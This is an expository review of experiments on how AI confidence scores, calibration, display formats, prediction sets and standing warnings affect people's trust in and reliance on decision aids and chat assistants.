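Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, varied both the reliability of an aid and whether it displayed its confidence. Their analysis covered 34 people, who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. They worked with three aids, one less accurate than they were, one about as accurate and one more accurate. In half the trials, the aid displayed its confidence in each direction as a score up to 100, calibrated to the difficulty of the trial and the reliability of the aid.

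When participants made the choice themselves, they were right 82.2% of the time with the confidence display and 78.8% without it. The difference was significant only for the most accurate aid. This is weak evidence that confidence scores help once a system is good enough, because the aid without a confidence display seems to have given no guidance at all on these trials. The gain of 3.4 points could have come from knowing which direction the aid favoured, and people might have done just as well with a plain arrow.

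The comparison is cleaner in the trials where the aid made the choice and participants rated their agreement with it from 1 to 8, because they could see the aid's choice under both displays and only the confidence differed. Displaying confidence increased agreement only with the most accurate aid. On hard trials, participants' ratings distinguished all three aids when confidence was visible, but only the best from the worst when it wasn't. The scores seem to have helped people work out how reliable each aid was overall. If the scores are accurate, case confidence may therefore help even users who don't adjust to it from one case to the next.

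Participants' opinions of the aids still depended more on reliability than on whether the aids showed their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the usefulness of the three aids at 45, 55 and 67, from least to most reliable. Across all three, the average rating was 59 when the aids showed their confidence and 54 when they didn't.

### Which information changes trust and which changes decisions

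These experiments suggest that people's reported trust in a system depends mostly on its record. Trust rises when people see the system succeed and, to a smaller degree, when they hear that it is accurate. A confidence score mainly affects how people judge the individual prediction, and it changes their decisions when they can see that the scores vary. Rechkemmer and Yin's large differences in observed accuracy give the claim about trust good support. The claim about confidence scores relies heavily on Zhang and colleagues' 72 workers, although the pilots, mission planners and radar observers in earlier experiments responded in the same way.

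A trust questionnaire can miss a change in people's decisions, because how much people say they trust a model is partly separate from how they act on its predictions. Nizri and colleagues showed people different versions of a model's scores and asked how much they trusted the model. The trust ratings were about the same for every version, but how closely people's decisions followed the predictions differed significantly.

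A display can also improve people's opinion of a system even as they perform worse with it. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had people monitor poorly performing image classifiers. When a classifier showed low confidence on kinds of image it had never learned to recognise, as a well-designed one should, people thought better of how it worked, but they also decided faster and performed worse.

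In Cohen and colleagues' study, people solving puzzles rated the display of probabilities highest for clarity, understanding and trust, though only the difference in clarity was significant. A designer relying on those ratings would choose probabilities over a written explanation or a chart of what the AI had looked at, but the accuracy results gave no firm reason to prefer any of the three to the bare answer. On the law questions, the students rated the AI's written explanations highest, and those explanations also produced the most right answers, 72.5% compared with 47.0% for probabilities.

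## Misleading confidence scores and what users learn

People can like a confidence display even when its scores are wrong. The scores may be too high (overconfidence) or too low (underconfidence), or they may not distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones. They may also be accurate on the developers' test cases but inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs, such as scans from a machine whose images were not in the training data.

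### When a bad score is worse than an honest rating

Dana, from the earlier example, is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. Suppose she believes every score and follows the aid whenever its score is above 70%. In each row below, half the cases have the higher score and half have the lower one.

| Kind of score | Stated accuracy | Actual accuracy | Dana's right answers with scores | With an honest overall rating |
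|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% and 60% | 90% and 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Overconfident | 99% and 85% | 90% and 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 65% and 50% | 90% and 60% | 70% | 75% |
| No separation | 90% and 60% | 75% and 75% | 72.5% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 90% and 60% | 60% and 50% | 65% | 70% |

A wrong score does harm only if it misleads users about whether the aid is more accurate than they are. The overconfident scores lead Dana to follow the aid every time, as she would with an honest rating of 75%. A colleague who is right 80% of the time would also follow it every time, and would get 75% right instead of 80%. Underconfident scores of 80% and 50% would not harm Dana, because she would still follow the aid only on the half of the cases where it is more accurate than she is.

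The scores with no separation average 75%, which is also how often the aid is right. A developer who compared only those two figures would find nothing wrong.

On unfamiliar inputs, an accurate overall rating would be 55%, and Dana would rely on her own judgment. But the manual probably still gives the old figure of 75%. If she believed it, she would follow the aid every time and get only 55% right, so she would do better even with the unreliable confidence scores. Someone has to measure the aid's accuracy again on the new cases before either display can help.

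### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested inaccurate confidence scores on 126 people recruited online. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. Participants were split into three groups of 42, and the AI was right 70% of the time in each. Its average confidence was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average.

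After ten practice photographs, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, and most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right. Their trust in the AI was similar whichever scores they saw. They could hardly have noticed that the scores were wrong, because they didn't learn which practice answers were right. Even with feedback, ten cases are far too few to reveal a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

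Participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. Overconfidence raised the misuse rate (over-acceptance) from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised the disuse rate (under-acceptance) from 73% to 83%. The disuse figures are high partly because they count every correct recommendation, including those that matched the participant's first answer and so left nothing to change.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how many answers the advice improved or spoiled among the 1,260 decisions in each group. The table includes a second experiment, with another 126 people, in which participants learned about the quality of the scores:

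| AI's average confidence | What participants learned about it | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Nothing | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| 70% | Nothing | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| 80% | Nothing | 236 | 145 | 91 |
| 60% | It was too low | 174 | 86 | 88 |
| 70% | It was accurate | 241 | 83 | 158 |
| 80% | It was too high | 173 | 72 | 101 |

In the first experiment, participants who saw inflated scores changed 57 more right answers to wrong ones than those who saw accurate scores, and they corrected no more wrong answers. The low scores led participants to reject a lot of correct advice. These scores averaged 60%, below the 65% accuracy people achieved on their own, so anyone who believed them had good reason to prefer their own answers.

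Li and colleagues defined calibration only by average confidence, so the calibrated scores may not have distinguished good advice from bad. The benefit may have come just from showing people figures around 70%. An accurate overall rating of 70% might have worked as well, but no group saw one.

### Warning users about the scores

In the second experiment, participants read a notice about the AI's calibration for at least ten seconds before the practice photographs. They also got feedback after each practice answer and learned how accurate they and the AI had been. About three quarters of the participants shown inaccurate confidence scores now recognised that the scores were inaccurate.

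The warning about overconfidence cut the number of right answers lost from 145 to 72. But participants also corrected 63 fewer wrong answers, and the change in their net gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With the warning about underconfidence, participants' trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 out of 7, even though the warning should have made them more willing to accept its advice. Their behaviour didn't change significantly.

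Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people judge a badly calibrated AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. The notice could explain part of the result for the overconfident AI, because its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. Participants who subtracted 20 points from every score would have thought the AI was right 60% of the time, and so less accurate than they were. This doesn't explain the result for the underconfident AI, where adding 20 points should have made people accept more advice.

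The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the comparison of warned and unwarned users is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment. Showing a misleading score with a warning still seems unwise, because a developer who knows enough to write the warning can usually correct the score.

### Learning what a score means

Users might work out the correction if they saw enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged more numerous and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They decided whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if they were right.

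The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, and the AI was "correct" in half the trials by design. Looking harder couldn't help, and neither could always agreeing, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. Each person saw one of four kinds of score:

| Kind of score | Best rule for calling the AI correct | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
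|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People adapted to scores that were too high or too low about as well as to the standard ones. With the overconfident scores, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They still fell short of the 97% accuracy that a perfect user of the scores could reach.

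Reversed scores were much harder. In the first ten trials, participants accepted 68% of wrong answers and only 51% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.4. By the end, d′ had risen to about 1.0, compared with 2.2 for the standard scores. The improvement was uneven. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants with reversed scores were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

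Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a user turns the stated confidence into a believed accuracy:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the user's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the user responds to differences between scores. After each result, the model adjusts both in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the believed accuracy. At the start, people treated a score of 50% as about 65%. People shown overconfident scores then lowered their baseline trust from 0.62 to −1.9, while those shown underconfident scores raised it from 0.57 to 2.5.

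With reversed scores, the people who learned ended with a w of about −2.2, meaning that they trusted the AI less as its confidence rose. The others ended near zero. They had stopped trusting the AI more when its confidence was higher but hadn't learned to trust it less, so they got almost no information from the scores.

Li and Steyvers's experiment is good evidence that people can learn to correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low. They are less likely to learn as quickly with other systems, because the scores in the experiment were extraordinarily informative. With the overconfident AI, answers marked 80% were right about 95% of the time and answers marked 60% only about 1% of the time, so participants mainly had to learn the score above which to trust an answer. If a system had a more ordinary fault, such as recommendations marked 90% being right 75% of the time, users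 would need to see roughly 30 recommendations with that score before they could clearly distinguish the gap from chance.

In ordinary work, users often don't find out whether a recommendation was right. Li and colleagues gave no feedback on their 30 main photographs, to imitate tasks where nobody can check the answer immediately. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when results come late or never. A weather forecaster sees the result the next day, but a lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the lender sees results only for applications that looked good enough to approve. Users who can learn only from their own cases may therefore correct for misleading scores in the range where they see results, but still misjudge the rest.

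### Scores altered to suit the user

Even accurate scores can mislead people who don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk by Kahneman and Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One version of the theory gives the felt probability as

felt probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

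With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. A designer who wants a score to feel like 90% would have to show about 97%.

Nizri and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to calibrated scores for rain and loan repayment. They tested it on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity and 175 acting as loan officers. Calibration alone made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores, but adding the correction made them follow more closely in both tasks.

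People can follow a score more closely without making better decisions. The rain task had no single right answer, since the choice depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Stretching scores toward 0% and 100% also makes the differences between cases easier to see, which could lead people to follow the scores more closely without correcting their sense of probability. Nizri and colleagues also made a large correction, using an approximate formula that turns 90% into almost 100% and 95% into slightly more than 100%.

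*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) had gone further and altered scores to raise accuracy directly. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right about 80% of the time. Everyone knew that figure, so they had an accurate overall rating as well as a score for each question.

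With unaltered scores, people were right 64% to 73% of the time before the advice, depending on the task, and 74% to 77% afterwards. They would have done better by copying it. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model on these responses to predict when people would move their answer and by how much, then used it to choose new scores by the rule

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The rule never changes which answer the AI recommends. A positive β raises every score. With α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 60% becomes 80% and a score of 90% becomes 96%. In tests with hundreds of people, the inflated scores made participants' final answers more accurate and made the participants more confident.

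This looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, where scores ten points too high cut the benefit of the advice by more than a third. A likely reason for the difference is how far the AI outperformed its users. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, it outperformed them by roughly 7 to 16 points and people accepted too little of its advice, so pushing them to accept more usually helped. On the city photographs with three possible answers, the AI outperformed people by only about five points, and pushing them to accept more made them lose more right answers.

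### The objection that altered scores mislead

A person who sees "96%" will reasonably take it to mean that the AI is right 96% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, the display has misled them, even if they make a better choice as a result. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede this. They say the method isn't ready for practical use and that they altered the scores to show why designers should study how people respond to advice. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou is more positive, calling the "worse" AI more beneficial for its user.

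Showing 97% in place of 90%, to correct for felt probabilities, would give a false impression to anyone who already reads 90% correctly, even though one could defend the correction as an attempt to give people a true impression. The altered number also misleads anyone who uses it for another purpose. If an error costs $100 and a check costs $5, the check is worthwhile at a 10% chance of error but not at 3%, so a user who saw 97% would skip a check worth making.

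Participants in Li and Steyvers' study learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials, so altering scores may stop working on users who get feedback, while users without feedback remain misled. Li and colleagues also worry about who chooses the alteration, because a company that can raise scores to improve decisions can also raise them to sell more loans. They call for an industry standard on whether anyone should alter scores at all.

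Multicalibration is a more honest way to fit scores to users, because a score of 70% still means that the answer is right 70% of the time for users at any given level of confidence. The gain in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's card game was small, but there was no kind of round in which the adjusted scores misled participants whose first guess had been right.

### When users borrow the AI's confidence

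Users also need a fair idea of their own accuracy to decide when to overrule an aid, and the aid's scores can distort that idea. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in their own answer each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, with an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants were right only about 64% of the time.

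While people worked with the AI, their average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's confidence of 80.4%, whether they started above or below it. It remained closer than at the start after the AI was removed. This happened whether participants made the final decision, shared it with the AI or watched the AI decide. Their accuracy didn't change, so most of the shift in confidence wasn't justified by better performance. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence made them more overconfident.

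Feedback weakened the drift. In the final stage, participants without feedback still had confidence significantly closer to the AI's than at the start, but those who learned the right answer after each case no longer did. No group did all 120 cases without an AI, so some of the change may have come from practice or from getting used to the confidence scale.

Such a drift can lead someone to reject good advice. Suppose Fara is right 64% of the time and knows it. If an independent aid that is 75% confident disagrees with her, and both answers are equally common, the chance that she is right is about 37%, so she should accept the aid's answer. If working with a confident AI has led her to believe that she is right 78% of the time, the same calculation gives 54%, and she will wrongly overrule the aid.

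The results fit this example. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose self-confidence was a poorer match for their accuracy rejected more correct advice (r = 0.34) and had slightly lower final accuracy (r = −0.22). They also accepted less wrong advice, as overconfident people would. These are correlations. Li and colleagues also measured the drift only in each person's average confidence, which can rise without making the person worse at telling their easy cases from their hard ones.

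In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied 94 people doing a similar task and found that those who judged their own accuracy poorly tended to make more of both errors. This pattern probably partly reflects skill, because the measure of over-reliance includes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. People who know little about incomes will make more of these mistakes and may also judge their own accuracy badly.

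Ma and colleagues then tried directly to make people's self-confidence more accurate. Two methods worked when people answered without an AI: asking them why their answer might be wrong, and telling them after each answer whether their confidence had been too high or too low. The questions were more demanding, and people liked them less. In a further experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence led them to reject correct advice less often and improved their results, but they accepted as much wrong advice as before. Feedback requires known answers, so it is easier to use in training than in daily work.

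## Numbers, words, trends and sets of answers as display formats

An accurate confidence score can be shown as a percentage, a word, a graph or a list of possible answers, but the format can't add information. "72%" and "72 cases out of 100" have the same Brier score, and replacing percentages with a few labels can lower the resolution but never raise it. If one format leads to better decisions than another, it's because people understand it more easily, notice it sooner or are more willing to act on it.

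### Percentages, frequencies and labels

Psychologists often recommend frequencies over percentages because people make fewer mistakes when reasoning with frequencies. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this on 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each participant judged 15 photographs of skin, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer, without feedback. The AI was right on 12. Participants saw its answer alone or with its raw confidence as a percentage, a percentage corrected for overconfidence, or a frequency based on the corrected figure.

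| Display | Disagreements with the AI | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 76 | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 91 | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 |
| Corrected percentage | 105 | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 |
| Frequency | 103 | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 |

Only the frequency display made people's switching follow the AI's confidence, but its format was unusual. When the corrected confidence was 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. The 51 comes from multiplying by 72% twice, whereas a plain frequency would have been "72 out of 100". At 95% confidence, the last number would be 90, so it rises by 39 between the two cases while the confidence rises by only 23 percentage points. That larger contrast may be why people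 responded, in which case the result supports this particular display more than frequencies in general.

Following the AI's confidence more closely didn't protect anyone from its errors. The AI was wrong on only three photographs, and its raw confidence on them was 94%, 82% and 64%, so a user who trusted high scores would have accepted at least one error. Only about a dozen people used each display, and the statistical tests treated each person's answers as independent.

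In an experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, people accepted more advice after seeing an accuracy figure, even when the figure was 50% on a task with two possible answers.

A much larger experiment compared words with numbers, but it measured ratings instead of decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, some saw 85% or 30%, and some saw the label in a more prominent bubble. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels than with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. The bubble did no better than the plain label and left people with a slightly worse overall impression of the chatbot. These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

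The level of confidence didn't matter much either. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, with no sign that this gap depended on the format. Each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a confident answer with an unconfident one. When 196 people in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) rated two systems with different percentages, their trust differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the earlier evidence that scores affect people mainly when they can see them vary.

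### How many levels, and what they mean

Labels can preserve most of the information in numeric scores. Suppose an aid gives four equally common scores, 95%, 85%, 65% and 55%, which have a resolution of 0.025. Merging them into two labels that mean 90% and 60% lowers the resolution to 0.0225, a loss of 10%. Dana, who is right 70% of the time whatever the aid's score, could reach 80% accuracy with either display. A colleague who is right 60% of the time could reach 76% with four scores and 75% with two labels.

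The position of the boundary matters more. If the designer used "high" only for the 95% cases, the remaining cases would be right 68% of the time on average. Dana would then rely on herself for all of them, even those at 85%, and could reach only 76% accuracy. A label should change at the point where the user's decision should change. The chemical-plant experiment is consistent with this, since students there treated the alarm levels almost as instructions to act or not.

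People also need to know what a confidence level refers to, and many don't. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Using words instead of percentages doesn't solve this, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

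Renaming a score may not help users much. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested scores for a model that answers questions about images. Users saw the same number labeled either as "AI confidence" or as a measure of the explanation's quality, and the label hardly affected their accuracy or over-acceptance. People seem to respond to the number regardless of its label, which is a problem if it measures something other than the chance that the answer is right.

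In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the AI's verdict came with a similarity rating, and participants learned that the AI called any pair above 60% a match. A similarity rating doesn't directly show confidence, so the user has to work out how far it is from 60%. Ratings of 58% and 62% are both borderline, while a rating of 25% makes a "mismatch" verdict safer.

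In an earlier study, Kokje and colleagues found a marginal benefit from similarity ratings, but only when the advice was correct. Two other teams found no benefit, and none of the three studies found that the ratings reduced over-acceptance. By contrast, when Kokje and colleagues gave people different figures for the AI's overall accuracy, people followed it more when the figure was higher, although its real accuracy never changed.

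*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to translate confidence into familiar categories or, better, into suggested actions, and to keep numbers for settings where people expect statistics. This advice is design guidance rather than a finding from a user study. Suggested actions such as "order another test" divide confidence levels at the point where the decision changes, but the designer then has to assume how much a test would burden the user and how much an error would harm them.

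### Always visible, on request or only when trust seems wrong

A score that is always visible takes up attention. Kokje and colleagues showed the similarity rating only when participants pressed a key. The 77 participants asked for it on 13% of pairs and were no more accurate overall than when it was always visible. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (20% of pairs) than when it was right (12%), so they had some sense of which verdicts were doubtful. They made more errors on the pairs where they asked. Kokje and colleagues conclude that the ratings did harm, but participants probably asked about pairs they found difficult and might have made the same errors without the rating.

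A display is more useful when a system's reliability changes from minute to minute, because people's trust changes slowly. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, summarises research in which trust stayed close to its previous level, fell more after a failure than it rose after a success, and changed less as people gained experience. A trend graph like the one in the icing simulator gives users a reason to adjust their trust before they have seen several failures.

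*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a simulated dogfight in which software flew the aircraft while the pilot did other tasks and could take over. A headset display showed a live estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The software revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers concluded that they had to slow the changes to a speed people could follow. The estimate was also hard to compute. Another indicator showed whether the aircraft was attacking or defending. Pilots found it useful, but some wanted it only when they were on the defensive.

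In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) built a system that gives a cue only when the user seems to trust it too much or too little. According to Taylor, the system compares the aid's probability of success, the user's probability of success, and the user's estimate of the aid's.

Over-trust: estimate of the aid > user's accuracy > aid's accuracy

Under-trust: estimate of the aid < user's accuracy < aid's accuracy

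The system can't observe the user's estimate, so it infers the estimate from what the user does. Suppose Dana, who is right 70% of the time, lets an aid decide a case on which it is right 60% of the time. She is acting as if the aid were more accurate than she is, so the system gives her a cue. If she overrules the aid on a case where it is right 90% of the time, she gets a cue in the opposite direction. When she already relies on the more accurate of the two, she gets no cue because the score shouldn't change her decision.

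Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue on 116 people who inspected roads for potholes using a simulated drone, whose automatic inspection could become less reliable depending on the weather. Taylor reports that every kind of cue improved trust calibration compared with no cue, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* adds that team performance improved too. This comparison can't show whether occasional cues work better than a score that is always visible. The method also needs good estimates of the user's accuracy and the aid's accuracy under current conditions. If either estimate is wrong, the cue will push people to trust the aid too much or too little.

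Pred-RC, a later method, decides when to show confidence information by predicting how likely the user is to rely on the system with and without that information. It does not classify the user's trust.

Designers could also show a warning only on low-confidence cases. If there are two score levels, this gives users the same information as two labels, as long as they know what it means when there is no warning. A user who thinks it means "certainly right" will trust a recommendation with 90% confidence too much.

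### Before or after the user's own answer

Many researchers recommend that people make their own decision before they see the AI's, so that they think about the case instead of simply accepting the AI's answer. Marusich, Files and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and similar measures, such as delaying the advice, improved decisions, especially for people who enjoy effortful thinking. They also cite Kunar and colleagues, who found that people searching an image missed fewer targets when they saw the computer's suggestions only after searching it themselves.

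The face-matching experiments tested two versions of the idea, using the AI's verdict without a similarity rating. In the first, 80 people could request the verdict and did so on 27% of pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when it was always visible. In the second, 86 people gave their own answer and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The published percentages give these error counts:

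| Errors per 1,000 face pairs | Verdict visible at once | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they saw | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total errors wasn't statistically significant. People who answered first accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw, but that comparison is a misleading measure of over-acceptance. With only two possible answers, a wrong verdict contradicts only people who are right, so the only change it can cause when shown after a disagreement is from a right answer to a wrong one. People who made the same mistake as the AI saw nothing to make them reconsider.

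On the pairs the AI got wrong, participants who answered before seeing its verdict were wrong 26% of the time at first. After the AI contradicted some of their answers, they were wrong 38% of the time, compared with 28% for people who saw the verdict immediately. This comparison involves only nine face pairs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Answering first helped on the pairs the AI got right, which were much more common.

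The delayed verdicts had no confidence scores, so none of this settles when to show one. A score might help people decide whether to accept advice they disagree with, as it did for the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it can't help people who never see the advice.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set shows the advice and the confidence in it together. The aid lists every answer it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, so a longer list means less certainty.

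Suppose an aid chooses between four diagnoses, and its developers want the right one to be on the list at least 90% of the time. They take 99 past cases with known diagnoses and note the probability that the aid gave the right diagnosis in each. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and find that the 90th is 15%. From then on, the aid lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 15%:

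| | A | B | C | D | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 88% | 7% | 3% | 2% | A |
| Doubtful case | 45% | 30% | 18% | 7% | A, B, C |

This method, conformal prediction, works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones. It has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which puts the right diagnosis on the list. For n past cases and an error rate of α, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the general result, assuming no ties:

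1 − α ≤ chance that the list contains the right answer ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit holds however poor the aid is, but a poor aid meets it by listing nearly every answer, which is useless to the reader. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better language models needed shorter lists for the same guarantee, and that lists got longer as the required guarantee rose.

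*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that the guarantee is an average over all cases and doesn't apply to each one. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and 80% of cases are easy, the average is 90%. A doctor who relies on that figure for a hard case will be too confident. The 90% is an overall rating, while the length of the list indicates the confidence for each case. The method doesn't guarantee 90% for lists of any particular length either, so a list with only one diagnosis isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. Like any other overall rating, the figure may no longer hold if the cases change.

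A list is useful to someone who can choose well from it. If the probabilities in the doubtful case are accurate, diagnosis A is right 45% of the time, and the right diagnosis is on the list 93% of the time. A doctor who picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time when it is on the list will be right in 56% of such cases overall (0.93 × 0.60). Someone who picks at random will be right in only 31%, and would do better to accept A. A doctor who chooses only from the list will also miss the right diagnosis whenever the aid has left it out, even if they would have found it alone.

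*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested sets of answers in a preregistered experiment. Participants received no help, a list of fixed length, or a conformal list whose length varied with the case. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so comparing them isolates the value of varying the length. The paper concludes that conformal lists improve decisions. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites an experiment by Babbar and colleagues in which lists also raised people's accuracy.

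How people use the lists is less clear. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls for studies that compare how people use a list with the best possible strategies for using it, and that account for what experts know that the AI doesn't. It also points out that research on the method has prioritized the guarantee over things users may care about more, such as the length of the lists or the consequences of a wrong decision.

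### Showing the top two answers

A simpler display always shows two answers. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported testing it on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, because people had the best chance of contributing there. Participants recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. On 122 test questions, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time when they saw two answers. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time.

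| Questions | Gain from seeing two answers |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer was right | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model's own answer was wrong | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |
| All 122 | 9.9 points |

Two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. Participants would have done almost as well by always copying its preferred answer. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

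A rough calculation from the two p-values suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, the p-value of 0.213 is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 14 points. The experiment had no group that saw a single answer, so it can't show whether the second answer added anything.

### Design choices with some support

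Neither the frequency display, the similarity ratings nor the top-two display clearly helped people when the AI was wrong. Some evidence supports the choices below, but most of it comes from one study.

| Design choice | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few levels, with boundaries where decisions should change | One study: Wiczorek and colleagues' chemical plant | A stricter ordinary alarm might have done as well |
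| A frequency instead of a percentage | One study: Cao and colleagues | Unusual wording, and no fall in over-acceptance |
| A cue only when the user seems to trust the aid too much or too little | One study: Okamura and Yamada | Needs good estimates of the user's and the aid's accuracy |
| Advice only after the user's answer contradicts it | One study: Kokje and colleagues | No clear gain over advice at once, and no help with shared mistakes |
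| Prediction sets | Two studies: *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, and Babbar and colleagues | The guarantee is only an average |
| Top two answers when confidence is low | One study: Xu and colleagues | No comparison with a single answer |

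## Language models: standing warnings and confidence for each answer

Designers of chat assistants have the same two options. They can display a fixed notice that the assistant can make mistakes, or have it express how certain each answer is, with a percentage, coloured highlighting or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes warnings to double-check answers as ubiquitous on the major platforms, and notes that users still often accept wrong answers without checking.

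Signals of certainty about individual answers are less consistent. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that search engines built on language models already hedge some of their answers. But Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users usually can't see the probabilities a model computes, so they have to judge its certainty from its language alone.

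### What a fixed notice can do

The warning that an assistant "can make mistakes" is an overall rating without a number. It is true of an assistant that is right 60% of the time and of one that is right 99% of the time, so users can't tell from it how readily to agree with the answers. Like any overall rating, it also doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

When errors are rare, checking every answer can cost more than it saves. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer costs $20, and a check costs $2 and always reveals the right answer. Checking everything costs $2 per answer, while checking nothing costs an average of $1 per answer in errors, so a sensible user ignores a standing warning to check every answer. Now suppose the assistant marks one answer in ten as doubtful, and 32% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Checking only the marked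 answers lowers the average cost to $0.56 per answer.

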